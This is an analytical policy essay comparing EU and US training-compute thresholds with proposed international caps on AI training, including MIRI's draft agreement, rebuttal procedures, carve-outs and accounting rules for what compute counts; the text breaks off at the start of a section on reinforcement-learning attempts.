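# What domestic definitions of training compute offer to an international cap on AI training

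## What do existing laws do with a training-compute number, and what would a treaty cap do with it?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written thresholds for training compute into legal texts, usually as a single very large number. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify a regulator, publish documents or report accidents, but may go on training. Such a threshold is a *disclosure trigger*. Over the same period, researchers and campaigners have drafted international agreements that would instead set a *training cap*, a threshold above which nobody may train. Several disclosure triggers are law today, but no treaty with a training cap is in force.

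Drafters of a cap can therefore borrow wording from statutes that officials and company lawyers already work with. But legislators chose that wording for laws that only require paperwork, and whether it would also work in a cap depends on details that rarely matter under those laws.

### Operations and the stages of training

A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP is the usual abbreviation for a count of these steps. This count is a total, unlike the operations per second that chip makers advertise, which is a rate. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The number 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and 10^26 is a hundred times as large.

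MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives an example in which sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants states to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task.) Each chip would therefore perform about 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, 1,000 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days, and 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 in the same time.

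Most of this arithmetic goes into adjusting the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. In *pre-training*, the first large run, software has the model predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This stage produces the model's general abilities. *Post-training*, which modifies the resulting model, includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns from selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. Running the finished model for users is called inference. The boundary between training and inference is unclear because developers also run models to write training material for other models (synthetic data) or train a small model on the outputs of a larger parent model (distillation). Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International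 Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals since 2023, note that specialists still disagree about whether a threshold should cover pre-training alone or also post-training and inference.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators care about what a model can do, but MIRI objects to basing a threshold on abilities because nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. Tests on finished models are also weak evidence of what they can do. Scholefield and colleagues report that rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be no use to an amateur who wants to build a weapon.

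A developer can estimate training compute before starting, because it decides how many chips to run and for how long. This also makes it hard to cross a threshold by accident. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and an outsider can in principle find the chips, count them and check what they are doing. Because compute costs money, a high threshold affects rich developers but not students or small firms.

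The link between compute and ability is empirical. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular curves that show a model's error in predicting unseen text falling as pre-training compute rises. MIRI relies on this link but acknowledges its limits. The error figure means nothing until it is tied to real-world performance, and the curves assume that algorithms and data quality stay fixed, when in fact both change. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold every year, and adds that newer data suggest a faster fall. At a threefold rate, training at a fixed legal threshold would, after a little over two years, produce a level of ability that needed ten times as much compute when the law was written.

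The other possible proxies are no better than compute. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the number of weights in a model tracks training compute but is harder to monitor, data quality has no standard measure, and a model's design is hard to quantify. PauseAI, a campaign group, also includes in its threshold any model expected to be more capable than GPT-4, but concedes that this part may be hard to enforce. Compute remains the preferred proxy largely because it can be counted in advance.

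How much the roughness of a training-compute number matters depends on how the number is used. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues draw on, describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look. Some errors are acceptable in a filter because the closer look will correct many of them.

### The domestic numbers

Every instrument in the table below uses compute in roughly this way. The statuses are those of early December 2026.

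| Instrument | Threshold | What follows from crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, and so of systemic risk; notification and added safety duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule | 10^26 | Regular reports under the order | Proposed September 2024; never final |
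| US export-control rule on model weights | 10^26 | Licence to export the weights of closed models | Issued January 2025; rescission announced May 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publication of safety documents; incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | 10^26 | Much the same, with faster incident reports and a filed disclosure statement | In force from 1 January 2027 |
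| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same, with independent audits | Most provisions in force from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced | 10^26 | Publication and incident reports; audits for larger developers; exposure to emergency orders | Introduced July 2026; not law |

The European threshold is the lowest, and the only one that works through a presumption. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which follows the consolidated version of July 2026, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider may try to show otherwise. The Commission can also decide to place a model in the systemic-risk class, with regard to a list of other criteria, so a model trained with less compute can still be included.

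In the United States, 10^26 entered federal policy with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that was to formalize its reporting requirement. The export-control rule of January 2025 is the only one in the table that required companies to get permission rather than report information. They needed that permission to send a finished model's weights abroad, but could train a model of any size at home without it.

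After the federal order ended, states adopted its threshold. The Californian definition, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, covers a "foundation model" (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. All developers of such models must publish a report when they release one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, which the statute ties to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

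New York's law was stronger at first. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it also covered models distilled from frontier models. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison of the two states, shows that the amendments of March 2026 removed both provisions, along with a yearly audit. The amended law copies California's definition almost word for word and adds some requirements of its own. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer may not develop or operate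 a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This is a condition on development, but an undemanding one, because the statement covers names, addresses and owners, not the size of the model.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the same compute threshold of 10^26 and the same revenue threshold. According to Wilson Sonsini, Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of compliance. Three legislatures have now adopted the same figure and nearly the same wording. Much of this agreement comes from copying, so it is weak evidence that anyone has tested the wording against a developer determined to stay just under the threshold.

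In Congress, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act with the state laws, notes that the draft has the same figure.

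The FRONTIER Act would go further than the states by letting a federal official stop a training run. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, would lapse after 90 days, and could be renewed only on a fresh finding, with the burden of justification on the Secretary if the developer asks for a hearing. The compute number would only establish that the bill covers the developer, and the Secretary would decide whether to issue an order based on a judgement about the particular model.

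More recent proposals take a similar approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills under consideration in early December: a revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, under which every advanced model would need approval before release; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the federal centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to observe limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most measurable of those inputs, so CAISI could presumably use this power to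 set something close to a training cap for American companies. However, the draft is not yet law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### The treaty proposals

A training cap removes the second step, so no official has to find that a given model is dangerous. Exceeding the compute limit is itself unlawful. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty centered on a global ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report that the threshold was 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the American trigger, and that the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it.

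Other authors have suggested different thresholds with different consequences. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24 as the point at which international regulation should begin, and PauseAI suggests 10^25. Under Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23, and nobody could develop them above 2.5 × 10^25. Treaty drafters disagree by a factor of ten thousand about where control should start, and a list of their thresholds is misleading unless it also says what each one would trigger.

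The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend would let developers exceed its compute threshold, but only under rigorous oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers' models, information security and management, and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. As in domestic law, the threshold would determine who faces scrutiny, but the overseers would have more power. Definitions written for disclosure should transfer more easily to such a treaty than to a ban, since an auditor can investigate a doubtful case before anyone loses the right to train.

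The most detailed plan for a ban comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China, and supply the full text of an example agreement. Its thresholds work as follows:

- Training above 10^24 FLOP is forbidden.
- Post-training above 10^23 FLOP is forbidden, even on a model that existed before the agreement.
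- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs a declaration and approval in advance, and the coalition's authorities may monitor or pause it.

A developer would need no approval for training below 10^22. People could keep using older models, including those whose training exceeded 10^24, and could adapt them within the post-training limit. That limit is there to stop developers from improving a large pre-agreement model indefinitely.

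These numbers are well below the domestic ones. MIRI puts the training compute of two well-known open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A developer who repeated either run would cross none of the thresholds in the table above, including the European one, but would exceed the cap in the MIRI draft agreement several times over. The domestic laws are aimed at the few largest models in the world, while MIRI wants a limit far below the frontier that anyone with about a million dollars to spend on chips could reach.

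MIRI argues for such a low cap because nobody knows how much compute it would take to produce superintelligence, or an AI able to automate AI research, and a cap that is too high could be catastrophic, while one that is too low would only waste something valuable. It also expects a year or two to pass before any agreement takes effect, during which developers will become able to train more capable models with the same 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025, and if the threefold yearly gain in efficiency has held since then, a developer at the end of 2026 could match it with roughly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what the cap allows.

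For this reason the draft would restrict research into better algorithms as well as compute, and monitored runs would probably have to use methods that existed before the agreement. Without those restrictions, AI abilities would keep rising every year under a fixed cap. Domestic laws have no comparable restrictions, and a treaty that borrowed only their definition of compute would need another way to deal with better algorithms.

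A low cap also has drawbacks, which MIRI acknowledges. It would rule out useful models and be harder to police, since a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much less conspicuous than one of 10^26 on 100,000. The plan would bring clusters as small as sixteen H100s under monitoring, which MIRI admits probably cannot be done reliably. MIRI is somewhat reassured that such a cluster would need two years to reach the cap. That is reasonable for one cluster, but someone with fifty of them, hidden in different places and working on one model, would need about two weeks at the same rate if the links between them were fast enough. Scher and colleagues also say that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

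### What a definition has to settle

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The Californian definition adds the two, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the company has a frontier model. It would not have one if the law counted only the largest single run. This example is simple because it involves one company, one model and two undisputed figures. Real cases will be more complicated, and whoever writes a definition has to make five choices to give the number a clear meaning.

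Treaty drafters must decide what counts as training compute. The American statutes include reinforcement learning, but drafters must also decide whether to include the compute used for synthetic data, failed experiments and the training of a parent model. They must decide what to add together, which is difficult when a developer can split the work into several runs or several firms can share it. They must also choose how to measure compute, since the American texts count both integer and floating-point operations, the European text counts only floating-point operations, and an estimate made before training may differ from a count made afterward. The cap could bind the company that began the run, a later company that modifies the model, or the owner of the chips. Finally, drafters must give somebody the power to change the definition. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated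 act. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the regulator raise the American threshold but never lower it, whereas a cap would need to fall if each operation produces more capability every year.

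## How does a rebuttable presumption differ from a hard limit?

A rebuttable presumption is a conclusion that the law draws from a fact until somebody disproves it. For example, many legal systems presume that a person who has been missing for a certain number of years is dead, but drop the presumption if the person turns up. A hard limit applies regardless of the circumstances, so a driver who exceeds the speed limit has broken the law even if the road was empty. The EU attaches a presumption to 10^25 FLOP, whereas a training cap is a hard limit. The difference matters most to a developer whose model is over the threshold but harmless, because the developer could try to rebut the presumption but would still have violated the cap.

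### How a provider contests the European presumption

The binding rules are in six paragraphs of *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain them in more detail. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce it.

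The presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so a provider (roughly, the company that places the model on the European market) first has to decide whether its model is general-purpose. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission makes exceptions for models that meet these criteria but can do only a narrow set of tasks, and for models that don't meet them but are broadly capable.

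The provider should then estimate the model's cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. A company that decides on 1 March to begin a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in May therefore has until 15 March. The notice gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider calculated it. A provider with a lower estimate must track its compute during training and after release, and must notify the Commission if the total is going to cross the threshold.

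Article 52 lets the provider argue, along with the notice, that its model is an exception. The provider must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The provider bears the burden of proof. Since the model may not exist yet, the European Commission accepts forecasts as well as test results, including benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

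A provider could instead concede that its model is among the most capable and argue that it is safe anyway. However, the Commission will not exempt a model because of safety measures, whether existing or planned. In its view, a model that needs such measures still poses the risk, and the measures count only towards the provider's later duty to reduce that risk.

How convincing the arguments must be is less certain. According to the guidelines, they must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word is absent from Article 52, but it appears in the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that presumes from financial and user figures that a large online platform is a "gatekeeper" with special duties. The EU's General Court, quoted in a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, took "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in that law to mean that a company must cast doubt on the presumption "with a high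 degree of plausibility". ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to do so in 2024. It had argued that its market value came mainly from its business in China and so did not show a significant impact on the EU market, but the General Court disagreed, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. ByteDance appealed and argued at the hearing in May that it only had to call the presumption into question, not prove it wrong, according to Crofts (2026) in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*.

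Other companies have succeeded under the same law. Wolters Kluwer lists Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service among the platforms that avoided designation. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, a provider just over 10^25 FLOP with plainly mediocre benchmark forecasts would have a fair chance of rebutting the presumption, especially as the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

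A provider that contests the classification must still carry out the systemic-risk duties in the meantime. Before rejecting its arguments, the Commission has to send a draft decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to have been substantially incomplete or misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

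To designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. A provider that crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission risks both designation and a fine. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers three weeks later.

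### Why California and New York manage without a rebuttal

Under the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer cannot exempt a foundation model above 10^26 FLOP by arguing that it is harmless. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, does not allow this argument either. Under either law, a developer can only dispute whether its model has the broad training data, general output and many uses that make it a foundation model. The developer makes this judgement itself, and neither statute requires an official to confirm it in advance.

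The rigidity does little harm because crossing the line has few consequences. A developer below the revenue threshold must report serious incidents, and its release report need only give a web address, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Preparing a case for exemption would probably take longer than writing that report. Larger developers must do more, including sending the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of the model, but they too may keep training while they do so.

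The EU demands more of providers, including model evaluations and measures against systemic risk, and lets them contest their classification. This procedure depends on two things that a training cap lacks, a chance to correct mistakes and a moving standard of comparison. It would therefore be hard to apply to a cap, even though a cap has the harshest consequence of all and might seem to need an even more generous procedure.

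### Why the European test does not fit a cap

A cap applies before training, so a developer cannot yet test the finished model to rebut a presumption about it. The Commission faces a similar problem when a provider notifies early. It can rely on forecasts because it can reopen the case once the model has been trained and tested. If a treaty body reopened a case at that stage, the developer might already have copied the finished weights. Scher and colleagues would prefer a limit on abilities, and chose compute only because forecasts of abilities are so unreliable.

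The European standard of proof would cause more trouble than the timing. Suppose a treaty adopted the "most advanced models" test, and a developer applied to train a language model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the cap in the MIRI draft agreement. People would still be using the best models from before the treaty, and the developer could truthfully say that its own would be weaker. Almost every other applicant could say the same, so the cap would bind only those who tried to beat the existing frontier. Comparing new models only with others trained under the treaty would not help, because each exception would raise the level of capability that the next applicant's model had to stay below.

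In the EU this movement is deliberate. The Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" does not mean a fixed level, and it expects the level to rise as models improve. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, while the Commission had not committed to changing the number. As more models cross an ageing threshold, a test that exempts those behind the frontier becomes more useful. An international cap, however, is meant to stop the frontier from advancing, so any capability test would have to name fixed abilities, such as automating AI research, and somebody would have to predict before the training run whether the model would have them.

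The rule that obligations continue while a rebuttal is pending would also have a different effect under a cap. A European provider has to keep evaluating and documenting its model while the Commission considers the case, but a developer under a cap could not train until it won. That could take a long time. ByteDance waited almost two years between the 2024 judgment and the hearing of its appeal. The opposite rule would be worse, because a developer allowed to train while its case was pending might finish before the decision. A cap therefore has to keep the European rule, which makes the rebuttal an application for permission to train.

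### How the MIRI draft agreement handles exceptions

The MIRI draft is built around permission, but it also contains two presumptions. Under Article II, the parties must assume that AI development is aimed at creating superintelligence if it breaks the limits on training and lacks explicit authorisation. The European presumption treats compute as evidence of capability, whereas this one treats unauthorised compute as evidence of purpose. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Without the presumption, a party accusing a developer would have to show that the developer was trying to build such an AI, which would be almost impossible. With it, the accuser has to show only how much compute the developer used and that the developer had no authorisation.

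Article II gives no one a way to disprove the assumption. A state could still contest an accusation through the draft's dispute-resolution process, whose stated purpose is to minimise unnecessary "Protective Actions" against violators, but proof of innocent intentions would not make the training lawful. The assumption also refers to "the limits described in Article IV", which include both the outright bans and the requirement of approval for smaller runs. On a strict reading, a laboratory that trained a model with 3 × 10^22 FLOP and forgot to declare it would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence. The drafters probably do not want this, and could prevent it by adding a sentence that limits the assumption to runs large enough to be banned outright.

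Under Article IV, the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's administrative arm, may authorise exceptions in advance. These "carveouts" can cover safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's Director-General considers safe. A carveout can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. It can also create a "presumption of approval" for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China, as the first members of the Executive Council, can each veto any carveout.

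It is unclear how the presumption of approval would work. Runs in that middle band ordinarily need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either side may refuse or demand changes. Presumably an inspector would need a reason to refuse a run that falls under a carve-out, but the draft does not specify which reasons would be valid, or who would overrule an inspector who refused without one.

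MIRI's design also differs from the Commission's on safety measures. The Commission disregards a provider's precautions when it classifies a model, while MIRI's draft allows exceptions above the cap only under the Technical Body's supervision. These positions are compatible because a treaty could well reject a developer's own promises and still require outside inspectors. Much as the Commission can designate models below its threshold, the Technical Body can order a pause if monitoring of an approved run reveals worrying abilities.

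### A speech transcriber under the three designs

Suppose a developer plans to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that only turns speech into text. The task is unlikely to need nearly that much compute, but the training run would exceed every threshold at issue.

The European Commission's guidelines consider a transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. It meets the rule of thumb for general-purpose models, since it generates text and exceeds 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose if transcribing is all it can do competently. That reasoning does not depend on the amount of compute, so it should also hold at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would not have to give notice and would have no presumption to rebut. A weather model would be an even clearer case, because it does not generate language or pictures. But if the transcription model could also translate, summarise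 and answer questions, the presumption might well apply, and to rebut it the developer would have to show that the model fell short of the most advanced ones.

In California and New York, the developer would reach the same result by reading the definition of a foundation model, which requires a model to meet all three conditions. The developer may have trained the transcriber on a broad data set, but it did not design the model for generality of output, so it would file nothing. If it had misjudged the model, it would owe the state the reports and could be penalized for not filing them.

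Under the MIRI draft, the same run would be two hundred times over the cap. The draft defines AI to include any computational system that performs tasks requiring learning, and it does not exclude narrow models. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition is "possibly too broad" and would like to exclude obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a ban on one kind of AI might encourage researchers to invent another kind outside the definition. The developer would need a carve-out. Transcription is not among the named examples, so the Director-General would have to judge it safe, and even then the United States or China could veto the carve-out. If the developer went ahead without asking, the parties would have to assume that it was trying to build superintelligence, and demonstrating the finished product would not remove that assumption.

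This result is harsh for a transcriber, but partly avoidable. Article IV already requires developers to show inspectors the training code and data before a run in the monitored band. From these, an inspector could see that a weather model learns from atmospheric measurements and produces the same kind of data, without having to forecast its benchmark scores. The transcriber is a harder case because it learns from human speech and produces text, and a developer might later turn it into something more general. The Commission treats both models as narrow because of what they can competently do, which inspectors can measure only after training. A treaty could borrow the category of narrow models, but it would have to base the test on training data and type of output.

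### Whether a cap should have a way out

The main argument for allowing exceptions is that compute is a crude measure. The Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and a developer wrongly caught by a cap would lose the model rather than just face extra paperwork. A treaty that forbade large medical or scientific models that no party feared would give governments a reason to cheat or withdraw. The Digital Markets Act suggests that officials can grant exceptions without making a rule ineffective, since they exempted iMessage but not TikTok.

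But the Commission gains nothing when a provider loses, whereas rival powers might gain from each other's losses. If each had a veto, the United States could hold up a Chinese medical model until China conceded something unrelated, and China could do the same. Scher and colleagues favour numerical limits partly because they prevent disputes over what words mean, and cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Even under EU law, competitors take an interest in each other's exceptions. Wolters Kluwer notes that Opera, which makes a rival browser, prompted the General Court case over Microsoft's exemptions.

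Exceptions also make violations harder to prove. Under a treaty without exceptions, it is enough to show that a data centre used more compute on a training run than the cap allows. If some larger runs are lawful, an outside observer also has to know what the data centre was training. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three organisations complain that the most demanding European duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results. If critics in Europe distrust declarations from companies that the EU can fine, the United States and China are unlikely to trust declarations from each other's laboratories.

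These are good reasons to avoid arguments about individual models after the fact, but they do not show that a treaty can do without exceptions. MIRI wants one of the strictest caps anyone has proposed, and its draft still has carve-outs. Governments would haggle over the level of the cap in any case, but drafters can choose when governments negotiate the exceptions. If an annex listed the exempt kinds of model, with tests based on data and outputs, the parties could settle most cases before anyone had a particular project at stake. Some useful models would fall outside any list, so the treaty would still need a procedure for individual requests, and the outcomes would depend heavily on who votes.

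Another version of MIRI's plan, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that question differently. It requires a carve-out to win a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. No single state could block a carve-out, since that would take six votes if every member voted. But ten states could approve a run above the cap that the United States or China considered dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not think an agreement is viable without both countries. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days, though it can extend that period as often as it likes by giving notice.

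## Which computation has to be counted?

Exceptions matter only to a developer whose total exceeds the limit, and that total depends on which computation is counted. Besides the training run itself, a laboratory uses computation, often on the same chips, to generate training data with other models, score the new model's attempts at problems, test the result and try ideas that it later abandons. The existing texts differ on how much of this belongs in the total, and most leave large parts of the question open.

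### One laboratory, several totals

Suppose a laboratory pre-trains a language model with 100 billion (10^11) weights on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens, the short fragments of text that such models read and write. The usual estimate is six operations per weight per token, so pre-training takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, explained the six operations in the notes to its January 2025 rule on model weights, using a simple one-layer network. The forward pass, which turns an input into an output, needs one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, needs four more operations per weight.

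The table below lists the laboratory's other work, with invented figures. A reward model is a second model that scores the first model's answers during reinforcement learning.

| Activity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: producing attempts | 2 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the weights | 1 × 10^24 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 × 10^24 |
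| Training reward models | 0.5 × 10^24 |
| Failed experiments | 4 × 10^24 |
| Training the parent model | 3 × 10^25 |

The laboratory's total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP if it counts only the operations that update the model's own weights, and about 4.6 × 10^25, more than six times as much, if it counts everything. The European threshold of 10^25 lies between the two. If every item were a tenth as large, the totals would be 7 × 10^23 and 4.6 × 10^24, on either side of the 10^24 limit in the MIRI draft agreement.

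### How each text draws the line

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, defines the cumulative total of compute by purpose. It covers any work meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed, and its examples are fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission adopted a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, because it considered a complete list impossible when methods change so quickly. This moves the test from purpose towards effect. The recital alone might include failed experiments, since the laboratory intended them to improve the model, but the annex excludes them.

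The Commission applies this wide count only to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For the 10^23 FLOP threshold, which it uses to judge whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. The laboratory in the example would therefore report 7 × 10^24 FLOP for the 10^23 threshold and about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the 10^25 threshold, as explained below.

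American rules mostly set a compute threshold and give few instructions on what to count towards it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 left "trained" undefined and asked the Commerce Department to work out the technical conditions later. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes a little further. Under it, the count "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same wording. Neither statute mentions synthetic data, experiments, evaluations or parent models. Since "shall include" does not usually introduce a complete list, a court could add other items. New York's regulator could also do so by rule, but Cooley finds no equivalent power in California.

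The U.S. Department of Commerce's defunct export-control rule, the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), contains the most detailed American definition. The notes to its entry 4E091, which covers model weights, define "operations" as the mathematical operations used in every step of pre-training and any later training, excluding the collection and curation of training data. A further note covers data generated by another model.

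The MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters (its weights and similar values). Its examples include pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" and self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself. The definition does not mention synthetic data or parent models.

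The next table compares these texts. "Settled" means that the text or its official notes answer the question, although a court could overrule the Commission's guidelines. For open points, the table gives the likelier reading if there is one. It omits the executive order because the order left every row open except, presumably, pre-training.

| Activity | EU (10^25 threshold) | California and amended New York | US export rule, 4E091 | MIRI draft |
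|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Settled: counted | Settled: counted | Settled: counted | Settled: counted |
| Weight updates in later training | Settled: counted | Settled: counted | Settled: counted | Settled: counted |
| Reinforcement-learning attempts | Open; probably counted, because they contribute to capabilities | Open; probably counted as computing for reinforcement learning | Open; probably counted as a step in training | Open; probably counted as part of the optimising process |
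| Private synthetic data | Settled: counted, because it contributes to capabilities | Open | Settled: counted if one model's data exceed a 10% share of training | Open; probably not, because generating data optimises nothing |
| Public synthetic data | Settled: excluded, because it may look like any other public data | Open | Settled: excluded; no reason given | Open; probably not |
| Discarded synthetic samples | Settled: counted, because the laboratory needed them to find the good ones | Open | Open | Open; probably not |
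| Training reward models | Settled: excluded; no reason given | Open | Open | Settled as a run of its own; open whether to add it |
| Failed experiments | Settled: excluded, if only people learn from them | Open; probably not | Open; probably not | Settled for large hyperparameter searches: counted; otherwise separate runs |
| Evaluations | Settled: excluded, because they add no capability | Open; probably not | Open; probably not | Settled: not training, if no parameters change |
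| Training the parent model | Settled: excluded; no reason given | Open; probably not, because New York deleted its clause | Settled: counted if its data pass the 10% test and its weights are unpublished | Open; probably a separate run |

The questions the states leave open have done little harm so far. Even the widest count in the example, 4.6 × 10^25, is less than half the American threshold, so the laboratory could leave all of them unanswered without having to file anything.

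*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for accounting rules, which are a good starting point for judging the differences. The rules should leave developers little room for gaming, avoid discouraging responsible work on risk, and work the same way across companies and jurisdictions. The principles are meant to close the loophole that distillation can open, and to exempt openly available resources and work done only for safety. These aims can conflict, because every exemption that protects good work also gives developers a chance to relabel other work as exempt.

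### Attempts in reinforcement learning

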